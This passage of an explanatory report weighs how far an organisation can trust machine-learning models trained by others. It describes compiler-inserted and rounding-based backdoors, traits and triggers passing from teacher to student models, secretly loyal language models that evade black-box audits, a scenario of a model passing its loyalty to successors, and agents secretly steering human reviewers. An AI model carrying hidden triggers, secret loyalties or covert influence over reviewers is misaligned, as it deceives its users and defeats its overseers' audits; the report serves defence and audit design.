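A deep-learning compiler turns a trained network into fast code for a particular phone, processor or graphics card. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) carried out a version of Thompson's attack by modifying TVM, a popular compiler of this kind. The modified compiler adds code that replaces the model's answer when the input contains a trigger. The data, the architecture and the weights are all clean, so nobody can find the backdoor by examining them.

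One of their triggers for text is the spacing between seven uses of the word "and". If each gap can have nine lengths, there are about 4.8 million patterns. The one they chose didn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia, but a determined tester who knew the scheme could try them all. The image trigger changes a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by at most one brightness step per colour, which allows 2<sup>300</sup> patterns. Both triggers always worked, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

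Clifford and colleagues examined the compiled code of an infected language model and found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000. They think an inspector could find these lines only by knowing what to look for. They advise users of safety-critical models to reject proprietary compilers that nobody can verify and models that arrive already compiled. If the bank compiles the model itself, with a compiler it built from reviewed source, it avoids this attack unless the reviewers missed something.

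An unmodified compiler can also complete a backdoor that a dishonest trainer prepared. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) exploits the rounding differences that arise when compilers reorder calculations for speed. These differences are usually smaller than one part in a million, but a trainer can amplify them. Suppose a triggered input gives one unit the value 4.999999 before compilation and 5.000001 afterwards. The trainer can design the model to subtract 5 and apply a ReLU, so the unit outputs 0 before compilation and 0.000001 afterwards. Later layers can enlarge this signal until it determines the model's answer.

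They tested the attack on six image classifiers with three unmodified compilers, on ordinary processors and graphics cards. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time. On ordinary images, the compiled and uncompiled models gave the same answer at least 99.9% of the time. The attack also worked on two language models used as classifiers.

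A reproducible build or a second copy of the compiler would not expose this backdoor, because the compiler works correctly and gives the same result every time. The bank would have to test the compiled model, using the compiler and hardware it intends to use in practice. Chen and colleagues made one backdoor that worked 99.8% of the time with its target compiler on a graphics card, but only at chance level in five other configurations. Compiled models are also harder to test, because they usually lack the functions for computing gradients that many detectors need.

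Chen and colleagues also searched 100 popular models from Hugging Face and found that, for 31 of them, compilation changed the answer on some inputs. This is much weaker evidence of danger, because nobody had planted a trigger that works on any input. They looked for inputs on which the model's two best answers were almost tied, so a tiny rounding difference could decide between them.

### Traits that pass from model to model

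Thompson's backdoor passed from one compiler to the next without appearing in the source code. Something similar can happen when one model, the student, trains on text from another, the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can pick up a trait of the teacher from data that seems unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. After training on numbers from a teacher told that it loved wolves, it mentioned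 them in up to 50.4%.

When they removed the standard instruction that had preceded every training example, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect after training all the weights of a small model, so adapters can't be the whole explanation.

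Researchers also disagree about whether teacher and student must start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. Tang and colleagues detected transfer between models with different starting weights and data orders, but it was much weaker. Among students that showed the preference more strongly than every untreated comparison model, the typical increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and data order. Some models may be almost immune, since *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found essentially no effect in Ministral.

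Ordinary text carries traits more easily than numbers do. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model that favored a certain animal paraphrased unrelated sentences. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal.

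Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that training on short, harmless-looking answers could pass a liking for a politician or a country from one model to another, even between models from different companies. They tried eleven ways of cleaning the data, including filtering the answers with a model that knew exactly how the attack worked and having a model rewrite every answer, but none reliably stopped the transfer. However, unlike with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, the strength of the effect depended on the share of tainted examples, so a trainer could weaken it by adding clean data.

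A backdoor is harder to pass from a teacher model to a student model than a general preference is, because the teacher's answers reveal little about the backdoor unless the trigger is present. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that most earlier language-model backdoors didn't transfer to a student trained on the teacher's answers, although specially designed ones could. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that a backdoor that makes a model refuse requests did not transfer through number sequences.

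*Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred a backdoor that way between copies of the same model. The student learned to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. This took 90,000 examples when the student was trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next number. When it was trained on only the numbers, it first showed the behaviour after about 3.4 million examples. Draganov and colleagues also transferred preferences that appeared only after a password, and their audits of the finished models detected these less often than unconditional preferences.

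These results matter to the bank if it trains its own model on customer letters that Snoogle's model wrote. Employees could read every letter and find nothing wrong. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing ways of preventing such transfer require knowing which trait to block. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that could help after training. It uses the changes in a student model's weights to identify acquired traits, without needing the training data.

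The bank can also ask which model wrote each record, and avoid output from models that share a base with its own, since transfer is strongest between such models. But the teacher may have been trained on an earlier model's output, or with code that a model wrote. Programmers can rebuild a compiler from a few hundred bytes that someone has checked by hand, but nobody has a comparable starting point for a language model.

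## What an outside audit can certify

The bank might hire an auditor to examine Snoogle's model and how Snoogle trained it. The auditor would give the bank a signed statement, and its value would depend on what the auditor can truthfully sign while Snoogle controls the training. The table lists five possible statements, from easiest to hardest to support.

| Statement | What the auditor needs | What Snoogle could still have done |
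|---|---|---|
| This file scored 94% on these tests | The file and the tests | Planted a backdoor that the tests don't trigger |
| The deployed file is the file we tested | The hashes of both files, or an attestation from the machine that runs the model | Planted the backdoor before the test |
| The stated controls were in place during training | Documents, logs, interviews and preferably visits while training is under way | Evaded the controls, or tampered where the auditor didn't look |
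| The training followed its record | The transcript and a way to replay it, a proof of training, or attested hardware | Put the backdoor in the recorded data, code or random numbers |
| The model has no backdoor | No known form of access is enough | – |

Certifying a harder statement doesn't certify the easier ones. Snoogle could prove that a training run followed its record and then deliver a different file, so the bank would want several of these statements certified for the same file, identified by its hash.

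An auditor needs to have a particular file to report a test score for it. An auditor who only sent queries to Snoogle's servers can report only that whatever system answered during the audit scored 94%.

If the bank receives the weights, it can compare their hash with that of the audited model, but an API customer can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors build a statistical profile of a model to confirm that the deployed model is the one they examined. This may catch a careless substitution, but a profile based on the model's answers can't reveal an added signature backdoor.

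Auditors usually base statements about controls on samples. Suppose Snoogle requires two employees to approve every change to the training data, and it made 600 changes. An auditor who checks 30 of them at random and finds two approvals on each can truthfully report that result. If one of the 600 changes was improper, the auditor had a 5% chance of checking it, and would still have found two valid approvals if both approvers were complicit.

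An auditor who confirms that every training step matches the training log can rule out changes made by hand, but not invented records such as the courtyard loans.

No auditor can truthfully sign the last statement about an ordinary neural network, because no known method finds every backdoor. An auditor could sign it only for a model simple enough to understand completely, such as the two-weight loan classifier described at the beginning of this report.

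### Why queries are not enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compared what auditors can do with different kinds of access. As far as the public knew at the time, developers of leading proprietary models had given outside auditors only black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues make several arguments against relying on this:

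- A model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Queries are therefore unreliable for finding backdoors and other rare failures.
- A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place.
- Queries don't let the auditor study the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a harmful request, the auditor doesn't learn how the model behind it would have answered.
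- Someone with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people who had developed them on open models and then tried them on the closed ones.
- An auditor who can fine-tune the model may bring out harmful abilities that the developer had only suppressed.

Access to activations can also provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect conversations in which this didn't happen. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. This approach doesn't help when the behaviour depends on an unknown trigger.

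The signature backdoor supports Casper and colleagues' conclusion about queries, since only an auditor with the weights could find it. But the weights alone don't reveal the Fourier backdoor, and they may not show that training examples were poisoned. Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access to the code, training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. They note that auditors can use the training data to investigate poisoning.

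*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access. This access has advantages over examining only documents, because auditors can repeat queries easily, use the same method on any type of model, and see how the system would behave in practice. It also carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. But the results show only how the system behaves on the inputs the auditor tried, and the paper leaves open when auditors need more access.

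### Secrecy and security

Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Criminals could also use a stolen model to harm the public. Some companies have also argued that auditors don't need to look inside the system. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

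One compromise is to let auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's servers without copying the weights. They can develop their methods on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. It is hard to decide which results auditors may take away. Casper and colleagues warn that the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the weights. Suppose a unit multiplies two activations by secret weights and adds the results. If an auditor sees a total of 0.5 for the activations (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1), the weights must be 0.5 and −1. For a unit with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 suitable observations would be enough.

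Auditors can instead work at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional penalties can discourage leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

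Keeping tests secret can also protect the audit. Brundage and colleagues want test environments where the developer can't observe the auditor's tests and so can't prepare the model for them. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, in line with existing standards for financial audits.

These measures considerably weaken the security objection for a large developer with a secure site. They help the bank less if Snoogle keeps its training data secret to protect its main asset. Snoogle could reasonably let one auditor read the records under a confidentiality agreement, but the bank would then have to trust the auditor's judgement of them.

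### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much in access and effort, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for companies that develop the most capable models. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain, and they based their dates for the two highest levels on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon after January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | Typical access | What it can't detect | Expected to be ready |
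|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, some internal documents | Any intentional concealment | Already possible |
| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | All weights and training data, detailed logs with proofs of training | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
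| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade detection, unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

The conclusion an auditor might reach depends on the level of the audit. At level 1, the auditor could report that three weeks of queries revealed no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor could report having repeated the developer's own tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release procedure. At level 3, the auditor could state that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. At level 4, the auditor could state that the developer's compliance with limits on fine-tuning was confirmed through hardware attestation and cryptographic logs.

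Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all such developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They acknowledge that audits at these levels may find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. A trainer who plants a backdoor is committing fraud, so audits that are practical now do little to address the bank's concern.

A Level 4 audit is meant to rule out significant deception, but the list of what an auditor can't detect at that level should be longer. Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to reveal quite small hidden training runs. But Snoogle doesn't need a hidden run, because it can put its invented courtyard loans in the data it declares.

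The requirements for independence also rise across the four levels. At level 2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors not to depend on a single client, and they want staff to wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company. From level 3, they want someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. An auditor paid by the developer may fear losing future work after an unfavourable report, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

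A report can also become outdated quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that become invalid after a material change, but note that nobody has agreed on what counts as material. The bank can apply a stricter rule to a file it has received. If the report identifies the file by its hash, any change to the weights produces a file that the report doesn't cover.

### Audits inside attested hardware

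An auditor may want to hide its test questions from the developer, who may want to hide the model's weights from the auditor. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that both load their files into a trusted execution environment, which runs the tests. The parties then publish the results and an attestation in a public registry, so users can later check that they are using the model that passed. The paper also describes a prototype that ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

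This supports the two easiest statements in the table, that a model achieved a certain score and that the deployed model is the one tested. The auditor doesn't have to trust the developer to run the tests correctly, and the customer doesn't have to trust it to deploy the right file. But both have to trust the hardware, which someone with physical access may be able to compromise.

Such an audit is no better at finding triggers than any other audit that runs the same tests. It could support stronger statements if the auditor also ran white-box tools inside the environment, or if the model were trained there.

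The technique is still at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a similar arrangement on Nvidia H100 processors, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

### What the rules require

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from laws that rely on developers' self-reporting to laws that require independent verification. Illinois enacted the first US state law of the second type in July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

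Starting in 2028, these developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, governs itself and protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. The law therefore covers the training process indirectly. An auditor could find that the developer failed to prevent an employee from altering the weights without permission, but an alteration ordered by the company's management would not count as unauthorised.

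According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full audit report, while the public gets a redacted summary. A bank that relies on the model would see only the summary. Most vendors are also too small for the law to cover. For example, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is less than a hundredth of the law's threshold.

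California has concentrated on who may act as an auditor. The 2025 versions of two bills would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state (AB 1405) and let private organisations certify developers' safety practices (SB 813). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that California laws signed in autumn 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors. Such a process can exclude unqualified auditors, but it doesn't by itself give qualified ones access to training records.

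On paper, the EU's AI Act covers more of the training process. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained the model and where the data came from, and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The office can also evaluate a model itself and demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for independent outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, but allows exceptions, for instance when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. None of this requires the provider to rerun the training or prove that it happened as documented.

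The Act also puts systems that assess people's creditworthiness in its high-risk category. Once the rules for that category apply, providers will have to protect such systems against poisoned data and tampered components. But providers will assess their own compliance, so the bank could not assume that an outsider had examined Snoogle's model.

In the White House accord of September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They also agreed to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls work as intended, and to give the reports to a board committee. An auditor could therefore report on the controls during training. Whether it could also confirm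 that training followed its record depends on the access each company grants.

The accord is voluntary. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), and it has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which also includes independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring.

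At a meeting with government officials on 3 December 2026, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the January date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist. For models that the companies have already trained, the auditors will have to rely on records and interviews.

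Some developers have also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An evaluator present during training could notice a suspicious change to the data or code when it happens. That makes a statement about controls more credible, but the evaluator couldn't read every record or recognise every harmful combination.

### Government tests of foreign models

A government may want to know whether a foreign model is safe to use even though it doesn't control the developer. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, one of the DeepSeek models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were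 12 times as likely as those based on the US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

Anyone can exploit these serious weaknesses, while a backdoor gives an advantage to whoever knows the trigger. Poor safety training would explain the results without any hidden mechanism. A better score wouldn't have ruled out a backdoor in the models. Like CrowdStrike's finding about insecure code, the evaluation can justify not using a model, but it doesn't establish what the developer intended.

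Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, an evaluator can identify the exact file it tested and use white-box methods on it. A government could also afford to train honest models for comparison, which most customers can't. But unless the developer cooperates, the evaluator can't interview its staff or inspect its controls or training records. The evaluator can therefore support the two easiest statements in the table and report what its detection methods found, but it can't say how the developer trained the model.

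Governments can also keep their criteria secret. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the US government was not publishing its rules for frontier models. A customer who doesn't know the criteria can't judge what it means for a model to pass a government test.

### Deterrence and false assurance

The best argument for auditing the training process is that it might expose a backdoor that nobody could find in the model's weights. The people who planted it may have left traces elsewhere, such as a message to a colleague or an unexplained change to a program, which auditors might find by reading logs and interviewing staff. Casper and colleagues also argue that having to show auditors how they work can deter developers from taking risks.

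How much an audit deters depends on the chance of discovery and what discovery would cost. Suppose an audit has a 10% chance of exposing Snoogle before it makes any money from the backdoor, and the only penalty is a fine of $1 million. Planting the backdoor is then profitable on average if it would bring in more than about $111,000. If exposure would also cost Snoogle $100 million in lost business, that threshold rises to about $11.2 million.

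The Illinois law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. For companies with revenue above $500 million, the threat to their reputation probably matters more than the fine. Audits may deter individual employees more effectively than fines deter companies, since an employee also has to hide the tampering from the employer.

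One argument against such audits is that customers may read too much into them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a developer that hires an evaluator for a narrow set of tests and gets a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system even if the tests don't cover the main risks. She also criticises the White House accord for not defining who may carry out assessments or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord's text supports her criticism.

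TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, raised a related objection to the Illinois law, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. It said the law would require private auditors to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's House sponsor replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. This addresses whether auditors are available, but not whether two of them would reach the same conclusion.

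Another objection, raised by the director of a group of AI start-ups in Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), is that the audits are expensive for small companies. This is a weak objection to the Illinois law, which exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less, though it would matter if legislators lowered the threshold. The same article quotes Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania, who regards audits as a basic safeguard, not the upper limit of accountability.

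An audit that gives false assurance can leave its recipient worse off than no audit. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 2% chance that Snoogle's model has a backdoor, and an audit would expose 5% of such backdoors. A clean report lowers the chance only to about 1.9%, so the bank learns almost nothing. If it then stops comparing stated incomes with payslips because the model is "audited", it loses a check that could have stopped some applications that trigger the backdoor.

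The bank can avoid this by asking the auditor to state the audit's limits in the report, including what Snoogle refused to show. The bank could then keep its other safeguards in place and treat the audit as a reason for Snoogle to behave honestly.

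## Training in-house and what must still be trusted

The bank can train the model itself instead of relying on audits of Snoogle's work. It then controls the random numbers, the order of the examples and the final weights, so Snoogle cannot alter them. But the impossibility proofs apply equally to anyone else who can influence the training, such as an employee, the author of a software package or the developer of a model that the bank starts from.

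### What it costs

A small classifier for data in tables costs almost nothing to train. Suppose one training run for a model with 100 decision trees takes ten seconds on a rented machine that costs 20 cents an hour. The bank could try 1,000 different settings in under three hours, for about 56 cents. Staff cost far more. If a data scientist costs the bank $200,000 a year and spends three months on the model, their time costs $50,000. Even if the bank hired Snoogle, it would still have to do some of this work, such as collecting its records and testing the result.

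Fine-tuning an open-weight language model is also cheap. Suppose the bank trains a model with 8 billion weights on 100,000 past applications of 500 tokens each, passing through the data three times. At six operations per weight per token, this takes 7.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, or five hours on an Nvidia H100 that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Renting an H100 cost roughly $3 an hour in 2025, so the run would cost $15. With 70 billion weights it would cost about $130, and twenty such runs would cost about $2,600, so staff would again be the main expense.

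Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Costs therefore about doubled each year, somewhat more slowly than the growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016 that Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) had found. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* projected runs of over a billion dollars by 2027.

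The final run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI found that it accounted for less than half of the research computing budget at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic spent a total of $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

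### Weights, packages and chips from outside

A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model carries out only the last part of the training. It still has to trust the developer of the original weights and anyone who repackaged them. Neither a matching hash nor the bank's fine-tuning rules out a backdoor in those weights. The decision trees avoid this problem because their training doesn't start from anyone else's model.

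Both kinds of model depend on other people's software. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, kept a package with the same name on their own server, but the installer gave PyPI priority. Anyone who used the installer to get PyTorch's nightly test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package. When a program loaded the package, it sent out login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. PyTorch's developers said the stable releases were not affected.

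A similar attack in 2026 spread much faster. Attackers used a stolen access token to publish infected versions of LiteLLM, a library for sending requests to language models. The malware collected passwords and keys as soon as someone installed the library. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked the infected versions. The report estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the newest version.

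Neither attack is known to have planted a backdoor in a model. But someone with stolen keys could log in to the bank's training machines and change the data or a checkpoint, and a malicious package running there could change them directly.

PyPI recommends using a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, and waiting, for example, three days before installing a new release. A three-day wait would have kept out the infected versions of LiteLLM. It would not have fully protected users from torchtriton, which was available for about five days, or from the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so users need a way to make exceptions for them.

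Chips are harder to inspect than software. In 2023, Alexander Warnecke and colleagues modified the design of a commercial neural network accelerator so that it replaced a few of a model's weights as the model ran. This gave a traffic-sign classifier a backdoor that appeared in neither its software nor its stored weights. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence.

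A chip designer who wanted to plant a backdoor during the bank's training would have to make the chip recognise that particular job, which seems much harder than putting malicious code in a software package. The bank can also train its decision trees again on another manufacturer's processor and check that the results match. For a large network, this would double the computation, and rounding differences between the processors would make the results hard to compare.

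If the bank rents the chips, it must also trust the company that operates them. It can avoid this for the decision trees by using a computer in its own office.

### Employees and secret loyalties

An employee may already know the bank's tests and have permission to change the training data, while an outside attacker would first have to obtain that knowledge and access. Recent research on this threat concentrates on secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. The actor, called the principal, could be a foreign government or an executive of the company that trains the model.

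*A research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies secretly loyal models by how broad a range of conditions activates the loyalty and how freely the model chooses its actions. A backdoor that approves a loan whenever a certain phrase appears is narrow in both respects. At the other extreme, a model could look for ways to help its principal in every conversation. If the principal were a bank director, the model might favour companies the director owns without needing a signal.

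Nobody has shown that an insider has planted such a loyalty in a commercial model. The closest public case is Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company, xAI, said this was unintended and arose because the model could identify who had built it. The case shows that a released model can defer to one person without anyone telling its users, but it isn't evidence of sabotage.

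In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small Qwen models to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who could only send queries mostly failed to distinguish these models from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form.

Checking the training data did reveal the poisoned examples, and an organisation that trains in-house always has that data. However, these examples made up 3% to 12.5% of the data, while those Souly and colleagues used in pretraining were thousands of times rarer.

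Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider governments the most likely attackers of frontier models and insiders moderately likely ones. They are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers are a risk for a different reason, because they work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention. The report proposes several controls:

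- At least two people must approve any change to a dataset or a data filter, and any release of a model.
- Storage that allows each record to be written only once keeps a log of every change.
- Developers sign each checkpoint, and someone independent confirms that the released model matches an approved one.
- Testers add known malicious examples to the data to see whether the filters catch them.

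Under a two-person rule at the bank, an engineer could propose a change to the training records, and the system would compute a new Merkle root. A colleague from another department would examine the changed records and sign the root. The training program would start only if both the engineer and the colleague had signed the root.

The invented courtyard loans would look plausible, so the colleague has to check more than plausibility. The bank can compare every record with its own accounts. If it never paid out 250 of the loans, those 250 are invented. A bank that gets its records from Snoogle can't easily make this comparison.

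The rule fails if both people collude or if an executive can switch it off. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends that developers apply access controls to executives as well. The bank could give the second signing key to its internal auditors, who report to the board.

The controls also slow down work. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that companies may avoid them for this reason. They suggest dividing the data filters among separate teams so that no single employee understands the whole system, but warn that this could make the filters worse.

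They probably underestimate the risk of direct changes to the weights, which they give a lower priority because adding noise or deleting weights visibly worsens a model's performance. Crude changes do have this effect, but Eggen and colleagues planted some of their backdoors by hand without any loss of accuracy. Signed checkpoints are a better defence because they would reveal these changes too.

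Researchers mostly agree on which controls would help. In the October 2025 essay *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee called the problem very tractable and said the main obstacles were making people aware of the countermeasures and putting them into practice. The later report describes all its main approaches as significantly underdeveloped. Both can be true, because two-person approval is an old idea but nobody can yet reliably find a hidden loyalty in a finished model.

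### Code that a model wrote

An in-house training run may also depend on another model's output. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent in February 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share had passed 90% by November. A model that writes the code for training its successor has many of the same opportunities as a dishonest engineer. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario from Tom Davidson in which a secretly loyal model alters the training of its successors so that they share its loyalty. The loyalty could then outlast the people who planted it, as with Thompson's compiler.

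People see little of what these models do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week, of which employees read about 50. They estimate that the transcripts employees read cover at most 0.0001% of all agent activity. But this figure is about monitoring for harmful behaviour and doesn't show how much of the merged code people reviewed.

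Human approval may not help much if the reviewer relies on a model for advice. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which researchers secretly told the AI agent helping each person to favour one option. People chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by submitting flawed proposals and counting how many are rejected.

The bank is in a better position than a frontier developer. A program that trains 100 decision trees with a standard library may be fifty lines long, so an employee can read all of it, even if a model wrote it. The library is much longer, but many other people use and examine it.

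### National programmes

Some governments pay for their own models to avoid relying on foreign companies. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion weights. The developers estimated that the largest version would take about 90 days to train on 4,096 Nvidia processors. At $3 per processor-hour, that would cost about $27 million, far less than training a frontier model.

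Apertus's developers published the weights, the training code, intermediate checkpoints and the means to reconstruct the data. This matters more for trust than the model's nationality, because outsiders can examine the data and rerun parts of the training. A Swiss bank that uses Apertus still relies on someone else's training, but it can check much more than if the developers had published only the weights. The model also depends on American chips and on web text that anyone could have written.

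South Korea's programme to develop independent models shows how hard it is to avoid foreign components. The government funded several teams and eliminated one of them, Naver Cloud, in January 2026 after its model turned out to process images with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. A rule against borrowed weights removes one source of hidden backdoors, but it doesn't cover software, chips or staff.

A government that controls a national model could also secretly train it to be loyal to that government. Citizens, opposition parties and foreign customers may therefore not trust it more than a commercial model. Publishing the training records and letting outsiders check them would help, but a military programme would probably refuse to do so.

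### In-house training or several providers

Instead of training in-house, a recipient can divide its trust among several providers. If it needs only computing power, it can have other providers repeat parts of the training run. If it needs finished models, it can buy them from several developers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments do this, so that employees can use one company's model to check another's work. Monitoring tools should also come from a separate source, since they can be backdoored too. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier meant to block harmful requests.

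Suppose the bank buys loan models from Snoogle and a second vendor, and an employee reviews every application on which the models disagree. A trigger that works on only one model then leads to a review instead of a loan. If the models disagree on 8% of 10,000 applications a year and each review costs $25, the bank pays $20,000 a year for the reviews.

The vendors must be independent, however. If each model has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor, independently of the other, the chance that both do is 0.04%. If both vendors fine-tuned the same base model and any backdoor would come from that base model, the chance that both models have one is 2%, and the same trigger might work on both. The bank should ask each vendor which base model it used.

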